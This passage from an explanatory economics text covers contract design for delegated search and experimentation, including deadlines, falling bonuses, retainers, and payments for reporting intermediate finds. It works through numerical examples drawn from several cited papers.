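Using two agents can remove the difficulty. Suppose the firm knows that one agent has B and another has A, and either may have other projects too. The firm hires the first agent on debt at 20. If that search leaves the firm with less than 9, it hires the second on debt at 9. In the worst case, the firm keeps 20 a quarter of the time and 9 otherwise, which averages to the full 11.75. The first agent earns nothing for a free option worth 10, so having one no longer tempts them to skip B.

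But the agents must not be able to trade. If the first agent could pass a free option worth 10 to the second, they could skip B and share the payment of 1, and the firm would be back to 9.

### How far to trust the worst case

Every contract that guarantees the firm the full 5 leaves the agent indifferent about examining B. If an indifferent agent does nothing, the guarantee falls to zero. Lowering the debt level to 19 fixes this, because examining B then earns the agent 0.25 on average, and the firm is still guaranteed 4.75. The lower debt level also leaves room to give the agent a very small share of values below 19, which makes the agent hand over the best thing found.

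The guarantee covers unknown projects but not mistakes about the known one. Debt at 20 fails if examining B actually costs 6, whereas debt at 16 would still guarantee 4. A firm that relies on such a contract should therefore build it around a project it understands well, even if another looks somewhat better.

Planning for the worst case can also lower the firm's return. Suppose the firm thinks the agent may have a product worth 4 that costs 1 to examine. No contract that guarantees 5 pays anything for a value of 4, so the agent never examines the product. Paying 1 for a value of 4, and 20 for a value of 40, would raise the firm's return from 5 to 7.25. But if the agent can examine the product for free, the same payment makes them skip B, and the firm gets 3 instead of 8. The payment is worthwhile only if the firm thinks the first case is more than about twice as likely as the second. A firm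 with even a rough idea of those odds should use them to choose the contract.

Malladi (2026), in *Robustness in Search and Experimentation*, points out that maximising a guaranteed payoff in this static way suits one-off decisions, such as designing an institution that nobody can soon revise. In other settings, ignorance is temporary and people can adapt. A firm hiring for one senior post may have good reason to plan for the worst case, but a firm that hires through the same recruiter every month can try a contract, look at the candidates and change the terms. A contract with a poor guarantee may then be worth trying for what the firm learns.

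### Guarantees for a single noisy experiment

*False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a different guarantee to an engineer who decides whether to test a new product feature. The feature has either a default value that the firm and the engineer both know or, with a known probability, an alternative value that only the engineer knows. The test costs both of them. The firm launches the feature if the result clears a fixed statistical threshold, so it sometimes launches a worthless or harmful feature by chance.

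The engineer receives a bonus for any launch and a share of the feature's long-run value. If the feature proves harmful, the firm can charge the engineer for part of the loss, up to a limit. Liu and colleagues take what the firm would earn if it knew the alternative value, and judge each contract by the fraction of that amount it guarantees.

To guarantee the firm any positive fraction of its possible profit, the contract must make the engineer run exactly those tests that are worth their total cost. If the engineer skips a worthwhile test, the firm gets none of that profit, and if the engineer runs a wasteful one, the firm makes a loss. The main reason for debt is to protect further search, which doesn't apply here because the engineer stops after the test. The firm's concern is instead that the engineer will run tests that aren't worth their total cost.

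Without the limit on charges, giving the engineer a share of the value would solve the problem. If the engineer bears half the cost of the test and gets half the value, they get half the surplus, so they test only when the surplus isn't negative. The firm is then certain to get the other half of the surplus.

A launch bonus can guarantee the firm more than a share does. Suppose the default value is zero, the feature has its alternative value with a probability of 60%, and the test costs 0.75 in total, split evenly. The measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.875, and the firm uses the usual 5% significance test. With a bonus of 0.97, the engineer tests whenever the alternative value is at least 2.00, the break-even point. This guarantees the firm about 72% of the surplus, compared with 50% from the share. When the alternative value is 4, the firm keeps 87%. Under the bonus, better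 features earn the engineer more only because they launch more often, while a share also pays more for each launch. Liu and colleagues prove that a pure launch bonus is the unique best contract of this type whenever the default value is zero.

The limit on charges matters when the default value alone justifies the test. The engineer may then test a feature that carries a risk of harm, because the firm can't make them bear their full share of a large loss. If the limit is very low, no contract guarantees a positive fraction. At an intermediate limit, a contract must combine a bonus with a share to guarantee one, and at a high limit it must be a pure share. Even then, the contract may not guarantee a positive fraction, because the engineer may keep too much of the surplus.

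This case may be rare with ordinary significance tests. In Liu and colleagues' numerical example of it, harmful launches can reduce the expected surplus by at most about 0.002, while the test costs 0.75. The problem therefore arises only if the default value covers the cost almost exactly.

If the engineer's private knowledge can be a whole distribution of values, no combination of bonus and share guarantees a positive fraction. At the break-even point, two features can have the same expected value but different chances of launching. Only a pure share treats them alike, but because charges are limited, it pays too much for features that risk large losses. The firm can still guarantee a positive fraction if the guarantee covers only tests with a sufficiently large surplus, even if it must never expect a loss on any test. The best contract then combines a bonus and a share. The share rewards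 features that rarely succeed but are very valuable when they do, and the bonus lets the firm offer a smaller share and keep more of that value.

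## Setting deadlines, retainers and bonuses over time

In most of the examples so far, the recruiter could pay for every draw, and nobody minded how long the draws took. But a search for an executive or a new product can last months, and the agent may do nothing for much of that time. Ulbricht notes that in a long search the main difficulty is getting the agent to work at the right speed. The right contract then depends on how much money the agent has and how much they dislike risk.

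### Why an agent without savings needs a deadline

Suppose again that candidates' values are uniform between 0 and 1, each draw costs 0.02, and the firm wants someone worth at least 0.8. A bonus of 0.10 covers the average cost of the search, but a recruiter with no savings can't pay for the first draw. The firm therefore advances 0.02 before each draw. It can't see how the recruiter uses the money, so a recruiter who doesn't search can keep it and collect another 0.02 next time.

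Suppose the firm will fund at most N draws. On the last draw, a one-in-five chance of 0.10 is worth as much as keeping the advance. On the draw before that, a success also costs the recruiter the 0.02 they could have made on the last draw, so the bonus has to be 0.12. With k draws left and a chance q of success on each, the smallest bonus that works is

bonus = c/q + (k − 1)c

The recruiter can always make c per draw by idling, so the contract must leave them a rent of Nc. The table shows what this does to the firm if it hires nobody after a failed search:

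| Draws allowed | First bonus | Chance of success | Total surplus | Agent's rent | Firm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 20% | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 67% | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 89% | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 0.48 | 99% | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 40 | 0.88 | Over 99% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

The firm does best to stop the search after ten draws and offer a bonus that starts at 0.28 and falls by 0.02 a draw. The falling bonus also removes any reason for the recruiter to delay reporting a good candidate, because waiting another draw would reduce the bonus by as much as the extra advance. If the firm can choose a different target, it should ask for a candidate worth 0.6 and allow only six draws, which brings its return to about 0.60.

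After ten failures, the search is as promising as it was at the start, but the firm ends it because it would have to raise every earlier bonus if the recruiter expected more time. About one search in nine therefore fails through bad luck alone. A recruiter with 0.20 in savings could pay for the same ten draws without an advance. The plain bonus of 0.10 would then be enough, and the firm would keep 0.71 instead of 0.51.

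Lewis (2012), in *A theory of delegated search for the best alternative*, likewise finds that the optimal contract under moral hazard sets performance deadlines and pays bonuses for early completion. How far the principal can delegate depends on the agent's luck and initial resources. In the example, the firm must track how many draws remain and how much of the recruiter's own money is left. Pay also declines over time in Mason and Välimäki's *Dynamic Moral Hazard and Project Completion*, where the principal commits to a contract that pays only when the project is finished.

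The firm must be able to commit to the deadline. When the last draw fails, both sides would gain from another draw, and a recruiter who expects an extension has less reason to search now. Lewis and Ottaviani (2008), in *Search Agency*, study an agent who has no wealth to post as a bond and a principal who can offer only short contracts. Even when the principal can monitor progress, it can't credibly threaten to dismiss the agent for failing or to pay less for a late discovery.

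An early bonus may have to exceed the cost of searching even without advances. In *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (2026), each failure makes success look less likely, so an agent who secretly skips an early attempt is later more hopeful than the contract is designed for.

Rewards can strengthen towards a deadline. In *A continuous-time dynamic contracting problem with limited liability and finite horizon* (2026), the agent works continuously, and pay becomes more sensitive to performance as the end approaches. Strong incentives are risky early on, because a run of bad luck could leave the agent with nothing more to lose and the firm with no way to motivate them. This risk shrinks as time runs out. In a search, by contrast, the first success ends the job, so an early bonus also has to compensate the agent for the advances they give up.

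### If the contract can't describe a good result

All of this assumes that the contract can define success. When it can't, Lewis finds that the principal can use an option to buy what the agent finds at an agreed price. No court has to value the result, because the principal pays only if it thinks the result is worth the price.

The firm must also have some reason not to wait. If it loses nothing by waiting and the recruiter pays to find each candidate, the firm can keep turning candidates down and hope for a better one. A recruiter who expects this won't search. An expiry date limits the problem. Lewis finds that ordinary pay for performance is best when the contract can specify performance only in part.

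### A retainer and a falling bonus

*The When and How of Delegated Search*, by Zorc, Tsetlin and colleagues, studies a firm that hires a risk-averse agent who has savings and gives up other work while searching. The optimal contract pays a fee for every period and a bonus for finding a suitable option. The parties fix the bonuses when they sign. As the deadline approaches, the bonus falls and the firm accepts a wider range of options.

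A two-period example shows why. Suppose the recruiter can make one draw per period at a cost of 0.02 and gives up 0.01 of other income each period. We ignore risk for now and assume that a rejected candidate takes another job.

In the last period, the firm should accept anyone, because otherwise the post stays empty. The average candidate is worth 0.50, and finding one costs 0.03 including the lost income, so the last period is worth 0.47 to the firm. In the first period, it should therefore turn down anyone worth less than 0.47.

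The retainer is 0.01 in each period, to replace the lost income. The bonus on top of it has to cover the cost of the draw. Every candidate qualifies in the last period, so 0.02 is enough. In the first period only 53% qualify, so the bonus must be 0.02/0.53, or 0.038. The firm expects to keep 0.58 from the two periods together. Working backwards in the same way gives the terms for longer searches:

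| Periods left | Lowest acceptable value | Bonus | Firm expects to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.038 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.048 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.061 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.076 | 0.74 |
| No deadline | 0.76 | 0.082 | 0.76 |

The standard falls because the firm has fewer chances left to find someone better, and the bonus falls because a lower standard is easier to meet. The terms depend only on the number of periods left, so the firm can write them all into the contract at the start. Xiao (2026), in *Information Design of a Delegated Search*, also derives a series of falling standards, each set at the level where the agent's perceived return from one more search equals its cost.

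Zorc and colleagues separately state two further constraints that the contract has to satisfy in every period. To prevent idling, it can't pay more for delivering nobody than the 0.01 the recruiter could earn elsewhere. To prevent withholding, it must let a recruiter who has found a suitable candidate earn at least as much by delivering them as by keeping quiet.

The recruiter also has no reason to wait, because they only break even in later periods. If the firm instead offered 0.05 for any candidate in the last period, the recruiter could expect a profit of 0.03 in that period. The firm would then have to raise the first-period bonus from 0.038 to 0.068, because a recruiter who found someone early would lose that profit.

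### Paying for candidates the firm turns down

A recruiter who dislikes risk needs a larger bonus, because they may search and earn nothing for it. Let q be the chance of earning the bonus in one period, and let ρ measure how strongly the agent dislikes risk after using savings to spread gains and losses over time. Without discounting, the formula in Zorc and colleagues becomes

bonus = c + (1/ρ) × ln[q / (1 − (1 − q)e^(ρc))]

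Suppose ρ is 10, which describes a recruiter who would give up about 0.043 to avoid an even bet of winning or losing 0.10. The extra cost is small when success is likely but rises very quickly as it becomes rarer:

| Chance of earning the bonus | Bonus if the agent doesn't mind risk | Bonus if ρ is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 0.038 | 0.042 |
| 30% | 0.067 | 0.093 |
| 20% | 0.100 | 0.237 |
| 18% | 0.111 | None is enough |

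In this model, the agent's satisfaction from money has an upper limit, so beyond some point a larger bonus can't make up for a high chance of losing 0.02.

The firm can reduce the risk by paying for candidates it doesn't intend to hire. Suppose the deadline is far away and the firm spends 0.02 interviewing each candidate. Its cheapest policy is to pay a bonus of about 0.056 for anyone worth at least 0.58, but it should hire only those worth at least 0.71, rejecting about three in ten of the candidates it has paid for. The gain in this example is modest, about 0.005 over the best contract that pays only for people the firm hires. Near the deadline, the firm becomes less selective and hires everyone it pays for.

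If interviews cost the firm nothing, it should pay the recruiter for every candidate and do all the selecting itself. This achieves the first best when every period of search produces a candidate, because the recruiter then bears no risk. When some periods produce nobody, the recruiter bears some risk and the firm has to pay for it. This makes search more expensive and waiting less worthwhile, so the firm's hiring standard is never above the first-best standard.

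### When nobody can verify the value

If a court can't verify a candidate's value, the contract can still base pay on whether the recruiter delivered someone and whether the firm hired them. *The When and How of Delegated Search* finds that the best contract then has two stages. Early in the search, the recruiter gets a small bonus for every candidate delivered, whether or not the firm hires them. Later, the recruiter gets a bonus only if the firm hires the candidate. This bonus is larger than the early one but falls over time.

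Early on, the firm is selective, so a bonus paid only if the candidate is hired would be unlikely to pay out, making it an expensive way to pay a recruiter who dislikes risk. The firm therefore pays for every candidate the recruiter delivers and bears the cost of interviewing people it won't hire. Once the firm's standard has fallen far enough, letting the recruiter do the screening is cheaper.

The later stage works only if the firm commits to a hiring standard in advance, because a bonus due on hiring gives it a reason to reject people. Suppose one period is left and a draw costs the recruiter 0.30. A firm that has promised a bonus of b will hire only someone worth more than b, which happens with probability 1 − b. The recruiter's expected bonus is therefore b(1 − b), which is at most 0.25, so no bonus is enough to make them search. A payment of 0.30 for any candidate would leave the firm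 0.20 on average. Zorc and colleagues prove that there is no upper limit on what a firm can lose by using only a fixed bonus for accepted options, or only a percentage of their value.

A firm that can evaluate candidates at a cost could instead rely on the recruiter's assessments and check a few at random. Zorc and colleagues show that by checking rarely enough, the firm can get as close as it likes to what it would earn with an honest recruiter. But rarer checks require larger penalties. If the bonus is 0.02 and the firm checks 5% of reports, a recruiter who doesn't mind risk must lose at least 0.38 when caught inventing a candidate. A recruiter with no savings or with limited liability can't pay that.

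### Hiring an agent or searching in house

A firm with its own recruiters can avoid these contracts by doing the search itself. Zorc and colleagues compare this with hiring an agent who is more likely than the firm to find an option above any given standard in one period. The agent's advantage matters most when little time is left.

Suppose the firm's own search finds a candidate in half of all periods and costs 0.05 a period. An outside recruiter finds one every period but costs 0.15 a period, including the retainer. If the firm has one period, it gains 0.35 on average by using the recruiter and 0.20 by searching itself. With five periods, its own search is slightly better, at 0.46 compared with 0.45 for the recruiter. With no deadline, its own search brings 0.55 and the recruiter brings 0.45.

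A firm with plenty of time can wait for an excellent candidate, so a slow, cheap search suits it. When time is short, it will take almost anyone suitable, so it gains more from finding candidates quickly. If the firm in the example can switch, it should do its own search until two periods remain and then hire the recruiter. Zorc and colleagues show that once hiring the agent is the better choice, it remains so until the deadline.

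### Promising to take the first adequate solution

The firm may also want to continue the search once it has an adequate solution. Rahmani and Ramachandran (2021), in *Delegating Innovation Projects with Deadline*, ask whether it should give up the right to do so. When Xerox hired Jetfax to design fax hardware, it committed to using the first design that passed its acceptance tests. PayPal's contract with Workstage for a new office let it request more designs even if it already had one that met its needs.

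In their model, a designer submits one design per round and chooses how hard to work on it. The firm can go back to earlier designs, and it pays a single fixed fee at the end if any design is adequate. Keeping the right to continue can hurt the firm, but only if there is a deadline and the designer's effort can vary.

In one of their illustrations, high effort costs the designer 2 and produces an adequate design 80% of the time, while low effort costs 0.4 and produces one 25% of the time. There are two rounds, the firm spends 0.5 on evaluation in each, and the fee is 5.2. Suppose an adequate design is worth 12 on average.

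If the firm doesn't promise to take the first adequate design, it will ask for another unless the first is worth at least 21.5, and only one adequate design in six is worth that much. The designer would then have to do another round for no extra pay, so they put in little effort at first and work hard in the second round only if they still have nothing adequate. If the firm makes the promise, the designer works hard from the start, and the firm's expected profit rises from 5.17 to 5.93.

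If the firm can choose the fee, it should pay about 2.91, keep the right to continue and accept low effort in the first round. It then earns 7.11, compared with at most 6.85 if it makes the promise. Rahmani and Ramachandran solved 10,000 randomly generated cases, using the best fee for each policy. Making the promise was better in 18% of them, keeping the flexibility to continue was better in 62%, and the two tied in the rest. Choosing the better policy raised the firm's profit by about 10% on average in the cases where the promise was better and 8% where flexibility was better.

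The promise is most useful when the designer is highly capable and evaluation is moderately expensive. When evaluation is cheap, another design is often worth requesting. The promise adds little when evaluation is very expensive, because the designer knows the firm will stop anyway.

Much of the conflict arises because a single fee gives the designer nothing more for extra work that only the firm wants. If the fee stays at 5.2 but the firm pays another 0.4 whenever it asks for a new design after an adequate one, the designer again works hard from the start. The firm's profit rises to 6.52, more than under either policy with the fee alone. This works only if the designer has to do at least the low-effort work in the extra round, since a designer who could idle would keep the 0.4 without working.

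### Retained and contingency fees

Recruiters commonly offer two kinds of contract. According to SocialTalent's *What is Contingent Search?*, a contingency recruiter earns a fee, typically a percentage of the first-year salary, only if the client hires a candidate, while a retained recruiter is paid whatever the outcome.

A contingency fee resembles the option to buy, because the client pays only if it chooses to hire. It requires no proof of the candidate's quality, but it puts the whole risk of failure on the recruiter. In the two-period example, a contingency recruiter would need 0.057 for a first-period hire, compared with the retainer of 0.01 and bonus of 0.038, because the fee must also cover the other income the recruiter gives up. A recruiter who dislikes risk may therefore refuse a post that is hard to fill, or accept it and work on easier posts instead.

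A retainer solves that problem but, like any flat fee, gives the recruiter no incentive to search unless they hope for more work from the same client. The contract in Zorc and colleagues combines a retainer that only replaces the recruiter's other income with a bonus that provides the incentive. The bonus falls as the deadline approaches, whereas a fixed percentage of salary pays the same for a given hire in the first month or the sixth.

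According to SocialTalent, most contingency agreements also include a rebate or a free replacement if the new employee leaves within a set period. A court can easily verify that someone has left, so the clause ties pay to one aspect of quality even when the contract can't specify the rest. It works only if the client tracks departures, and SocialTalent warns that without tracking, clients fail to enforce a protection they have already paid for.

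## Getting the agent to report finds and to stop when prospects fade

During a long search, the agent usually learns things that the principal doesn't. A recruiter looking for an executive may meet someone whose introductions make later candidates easier to reach, or may suspect after repeated refusals that nobody suitable would take the post at the salary on offer. The firm must either make it worthwhile for the recruiter to report what they learn or find a contract that works without reports.

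### Finds that make further search cheaper

Lewis and Ottaviani study such intermediate finds in a preliminary draft. The agent can hide all or part of a find but can't claim more than they have. The firm writes a new contract every period, for instance because its managers change jobs too often to bind their successors.

Suppose each draw costs the recruiter 0.02 and has a 20% chance of producing the right candidate. It also has a 30% chance of producing a list of contacts that halves the cost of later draws. A firm that monitors the recruiter's progress pays a bonus of 0.10 if the recruiter finds the candidate before the list and 0.05 if afterwards, so the recruiter breaks even at both stages.

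A firm that can't monitor progress has a problem with these bonuses. The recruiter could hide the list and go on working for 0.10, when finding the candidate now costs only 0.05 on average. The firm can prevent this by paying for the list:

- 0.07 for a candidate found without the list
- 0.02 for reporting the list
- 0.05 for a candidate found after that report

A recruiter who hides the list now expects a profit of 0.07 − 0.05 = 0.02, the same amount they would get immediately by reporting it. Before the list turns up, each draw earns the recruiter 0.2 × 0.07 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.02 on average, which equals its cost. So the firm pays no more on average than it would with monitoring.

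Lewis and Ottaviani prove this for a model in which the agent also chooses how hard to search. The payment for each report equals the amount by which the report reduces the agent's expected later pay. Expected pay at every stage is the same as under monitoring, so the agent searches just as hard.

The firm has to pay for the report only because its contracts are short-term. Once it knows about the list, it will cut the next bonus to 0.05, because the recruiter will still search for that amount. If the firm could commit to future bonuses, it could promise 0.07 for the candidate throughout and never ask about the list. The recruiter would still break even at the outset, because the 0.02 gained from finding the list would replace the payment for reporting it.

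### Finds that make the agent content

Some finds have the opposite effect. Suppose the contacts don't make the search cheaper but help the recruiter with other work, and this help is worth 0.002 a period for as long as the search lasts. Suppose also that money is worth 5% less if it arrives a period later. A recruiter with the contacts could then do no searching and still get benefits worth 0.04 in total.

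Delivering the candidate ends those benefits, so the bonus must rise to 0.138 to cover both the average search cost of 0.10 and the 0.038 of future benefits that the recruiter gives up. Before the recruiter has the contacts, a bonus of 0.043 is enough because the hope of getting them is also a reason to search.

A recruiter who finds the right candidate straight away earns 0.043 by delivering them at once. If they report only the contacts and deliver the candidate a period later, they earn 0.138, worth 0.131 today. Paying for reports doesn't help, because the recruiter is already too keen to report only the contacts.

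The firm can foresee that some recruiters who report contacts will already have a candidate, so it won't raise the bonus to 0.138 immediately. Lewis and Ottaviani describe an equilibrium in which the bonus instead rises at the rate of interest, so a recruiter who is holding back a candidate neither gains nor loses by waiting, and delivers the candidate at an unpredictable time. The longer no candidate arrives, the surer the firm becomes that the recruiter is still searching, until it offers the full bonus. The firm therefore gets its candidate late and pays more than it should.

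Lewis and Ottaviani show this only for a special case with one intermediate level of find, but the reason for the delay is more general. The firm can't promise to keep the bonus low after a report, because a contented agent would stop working. If it could commit to 0.138 from the start, the agent would have no reason to wait, but the firm would overpay for a candidate found early. Monitoring is therefore most valuable when progress makes the agent less eager to finish.

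### When each failure is bad news

So far, a failed draw has told the agent nothing about the next one. In many projects, it is also evidence that there is nothing to find. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, use what has become the standard model of this. A project is either good or bad, and nobody knows which. If it is good, each period of effort succeeds with probability λ. If it is bad, effort never succeeds. Write β for the probability that the project is good. After a failed attempt, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

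new β = β(1 − λ) / (1 − βλ)

Suppose that half of all projects are good, an attempt at a good one succeeds half the time, each attempt costs 0.08, and success is worth 1. Out of 100 projects, 50 are good and 25 succeed at the first attempt. That leaves 25 good projects and 50 bad ones, so β falls to one-third. The second attempt succeeds for half of the remaining 25 good projects, which leaves 12.5 good projects and 50 bad ones, so β falls to one-fifth.

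| Attempt | Probability that the project is good | Chance of success | Bonus that covers the cost of the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 25% | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 17% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 10% | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 6% | 1.44 |

The search should stop after three failures, because a fourth attempt costs 0.08 for a 6% chance of gaining 1.

### Why the firm must pay for hidden optimism

The bonuses in the last column, 0.32, then 0.48, then 0.80, would let an agent who works every period break even on each attempt, but they would also make it profitable to delay. An agent who secretly does nothing for two periods has learned nothing and still thinks the project has an even chance of being good. The firm, believing it has seen two failures, offers 0.80. An attempt in the third period then gives the agent a 25% chance of earning 0.80, for an expected profit of 0.12 after the cost of the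 attempt.

To get the agent to work from the start, the firm must remove the gain from waiting. Without discounting, that means offering a bonus of 0.80 in all three periods. The agent then earns 0.16 on average whether it works throughout or skips one period and works in the other two. If everyone knew the project was good, a bonus of 0.16 would cover the cost of every attempt and leave no rent. The rent comes entirely from the agent's ability to stay more hopeful than the firm by not working.

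Each extra attempt makes this worse, because the bonus for the last attempt has to apply to all the earlier ones:

| Attempts allowed | Chance of success | Bonus in every period | Total surplus | Agent's rent | Firm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.32 | 0.170 | 0 | 0.170 |
| 2 | 38% | 0.48 | 0.235 | 0.040 | 0.195 |
| 3 | 44% | 0.80 | 0.248 | 0.160 | 0.088 |

The firm does best to stop after two attempts, although a third would be worth more than it costs. The deadlines in the last section arose because an agent without savings could keep the firm's advances for itself. Here the firm still wants an early deadline, even though the agent bears the cost of every attempt.

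If the agent can pay up front, the firm can again solve the problem by selling them the project for 0.248. Halac and colleagues show that hidden effort then costs the firm nothing, even though the agent's beliefs are hidden too.

### When agents also differ in ability

Suppose now that some agents are better than others at making a good project succeed, and that each knows their own ability before signing. An able agent succeeds half the time, as before, and a less able one 40% of the time. Two-thirds of agents are able. Both types should make up to three attempts, which creates a surplus of 0.248 with an able agent and 0.194 with a less able one.

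As with a recruiter who knows the field, the firm would lose nothing from hidden effort alone or from private knowledge alone. When both are present, an able agent has a reason to understate its ability so that it pays less for the project.

Halac and colleagues find that the firm should let the able agent search for as long as is efficient and stop the less able one earlier than is efficient. A shorter contract for the less able agent needs a smaller bonus, which reduces the profit an able agent could make by taking that contract.

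| Attempts allowed to the less able agent | Bonus for success | Paid up front | Rent of the able agent | Firm keeps on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.115 | 0.045 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.027 | 0.033 | 0.201 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.192 |
| 0 | None | None | 0 | 0.165 |

Two attempts are best in this example, but only slightly. The firm would keep 0.230 if it knew the agent's ability, so most of its loss is rent rather than forgone search. If fewer than about 60% of agents were able, the firm would allow all three attempts. Halac and colleagues note that such cases arise because time comes in whole periods. With very short periods, the firm would always stop the less able agent at least slightly too soon.

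The firm can offer these terms by selling the project to the agent and promising to buy back a success. A less able agent pays 0.027 for the project, and the firm will buy a success for 0.53 in either of the next two periods. An able agent pays 0.214, and the firm will buy a success for its full value of 1 in any of the next three periods. The larger up-front payment keeps the less able agent from choosing the able agent's contract.

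With discounting, the buy-back prices must rise over time. If money received next period is worth δ times as much as money today, the price that just keeps the less able agent working is

price now = (1 − δ) × c/(βλ) + δ × price next period

If δ is 0.9, the price is 0.52 in the first period and 0.53 in the second. The price rises because 0.52 would be too low for the second attempt. The rise is slow enough that an agent who succeeds early has no reason to hide the success, since waiting for the 0.53 would be worth only 0.48 today. Halac and colleagues show that their contracts therefore work just as well when only the agent sees a success, provided that the agent can prove it.

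The arrangement has been compared to contract farming, in which a company sells a farmer seeds and agrees in advance on prices for the crop. The farmer's skill and effort are hard to observe, and neither side knows whether the new seeds will suit the land.

The proof is complete only when an able agent should search longer than a less able one, or when there is no discounting. The first condition can fail because an able agent's failures are more informative. If an attempt cost 0.07 in the example, the able agent should stop after three failures, while the less able one should make a fourth attempt. An able agent who poses as less able may then work in some periods and idle in others, which makes the best contract hard to find.

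Learning is essential to the result. If everyone knew that the project was good, the firm would either refuse to hire less able agents or let them search for as long as was efficient. Limited liability also changes the result, because the agent can no longer buy the project. Both kinds of agent then earn a rent, and the firm typically stops both too early.

### Evidence that only the agent sees

In these models, the agent learns only of success or failure. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* also allows the agent to find evidence that the project is good, such as a promising microscope reading that only a specialist can interpret. This evidence has no direct value to the firm, but it shows that the work should continue.

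In the paper's main example, the project is good with probability 75%. An attempt costs 1 and success is worth 8. Each attempt has a 50% chance of success if the project is good and a 10% chance if it is poor. Each attempt on a good project also has a 10% chance of producing the evidence, and a poor project never produces it. The agent can't pay the firm.

If the firm saw the evidence too, it would offer a bonus of 3.68 for up to three attempts. Once the evidence appeared, it would cut the bonus to 2, which exactly covers the cost of working on a project that succeeds half the time, and let the agent continue until success. But if only the agent sees the evidence, they will hide it and keep working for 3.68. To get an honest report, the firm has to give the agent at least as much for reporting the evidence as they would get by hiding it.

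The best contract doesn't ask for reports. It announces a bonus for each period in advance:

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for success | 3.57 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 2 |

An agent who has seen no evidence by the end of the third period gives up, because a bonus of 2 is too small for a project that now looks doubtful. Agents who have seen evidence continue, as the firm wants, even though it doesn't know who they are.

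A single bonus schedule is enough because every agent who has the evidence knows the project is good, and so values the remaining bonuses equally no matter when the evidence appeared. If the firm pays the same bonuses with or without a report, these agents get exactly what they could get by hiding the evidence, which is the least the firm can pay to get them to report it.

The early bonuses are lower because the evidence is valuable to the agent. If it appears in the second period, the agent knows that working in the third gives an even chance of earning 3.68 at a cost of 1, an expected profit of 0.84. Work in the second period has a 3% chance of producing the evidence without a success, which adds about 0.025 to the expected return from working. The firm can therefore lower the bonus from 3.68 to 3.61. No high bonuses remain after the third period, so the firm has to pay the full 3.68 in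 that period.

The optimal contract and the firm's profit stay the same even if the agent can prove the evidence, for example with a laboratory record that nobody can forge. Proof stops an agent from inventing evidence, but no agent wants to do that when a report would only lead to a lower bonus. An agent can still hide real evidence by not reporting it.

More informative work can leave both sides worse off. In another example from the paper, the chance of finding evidence rises from 35% to 40% per attempt. A failed attempt is then a stronger sign of poor prospects, so an agent who idles is more optimistic than the firm by a wider margin and costs more to motivate. The firm responds by cutting the first stage from three periods to two, and the total surplus falls from 2.49 to 2.32.

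The contract depends on the firm keeping its promise. If the firm could set only one period's bonus at a time, it would cut the bonus to 2 as soon as it learned of the evidence, just as Lewis and Ottaviani's firm does after a cheaper search becomes possible. So the agent would keep the evidence quiet. The paper gives an example in which the agent reports no evidence in any equilibrium without random choices.

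The firm must also be able to see success. If the agent can hide a success and there is no discounting, the rising bonuses would lead them to hold it until the third period, so the firm should use a schedule that never rises. Inconclusive evidence that the project is good is harder to deal with, although a single schedule remains close to optimal when the evidence is nearly conclusive.

Bad news can be much easier to handle. The firm can get the first best if the agent may find proof that the project is poor, such a project isn't worth continuing, and proof turns up often enough for its absence to be encouraging. The firm pays a bonus that just covers the cost of an attempt for an agent who hasn't seen the proof. An agent who has seen it expects to lose money by continuing and stops voluntarily. The agent gains nothing by idling either, because an agent who works without finding proof becomes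 more hopeful than one who idles.

### A commission makes the agent try too few approaches

An agent who works hard may still work on the wrong things. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, the agent divides their effort among several approaches to a problem and can pay to come up with a new one. Each approach is either sound or flawed, and the problem may be easy or hard. When an approach fails, the agent can't tell whether it is flawed or the problem is hard.

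A good searcher should therefore sometimes return to an approach they had abandoned. Suppose each approach has a 50% chance of being sound, and the problem has a 50% chance of being easy. A sound approach succeeds at a rate of 2 per unit of effort on an easy problem and 1 on a hard one. After one unit of effort without success, the first approach has a 20.1% chance of being sound. If a second approach then fails for just as long, that chance rises to 20.8%, because the problem is now more likely to be hard, which makes the first failure weaker evidence of a flawed approach.

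Under a fixed commission, the agent widens the search too slowly, because they bear the whole cost of each new approach but get only part of the gain.

The size of the effect is easiest to see when both sides know how hard the problem is. Suppose that in the paper's continuous version, a sound approach has a success rate of 1 and the discount rate is 1. A unit of new approaches costs 0.50 and contains 0.85 sound ones on average. An agent who kept the whole value of success would put about 2.2 units of effort into each approach before adding another. At a commission of 80%, the agent acts as if a unit of new approaches cost 0.625 and puts about 2.8 units of effort into each, so at any given date they have tried about 22% fewer approaches. Below a commission of 59% (0.50/0.85), they wouldn't try any.

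The firm can do better with a commission that changes over time. If the difficulty is known, the commission should start high and fall. A new approach raises the chance of success for the rest of the search, so the firm gains most from approaches the agent starts early. Promising a lower commission later also gives the agent a reason to hurry.

Uncertainty about the difficulty has the opposite effect. As failures accumulate, the agent becomes less willing to pay for new approaches, so the firm may have to raise the commission to keep them exploring. The best commission can therefore fall, rise and fall again over time. If even a hard problem can be solved, the commission eventually falls towards the lowest rate at which the agent would try anything new.

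This schedule differs from the rising prices in Halac and colleagues because their agent may secretly do nothing and wait for a better moment, so their firm must make later work worthwhile without rewarding delay. Here the agent is willing to work but slow to try new ideas, and needs the strongest encouragement at the start. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* covers only contracts under which the agent keeps adding new approaches gradually. This leaves out deadlines, which might let the firm do even better.

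## Paying for advice about an option

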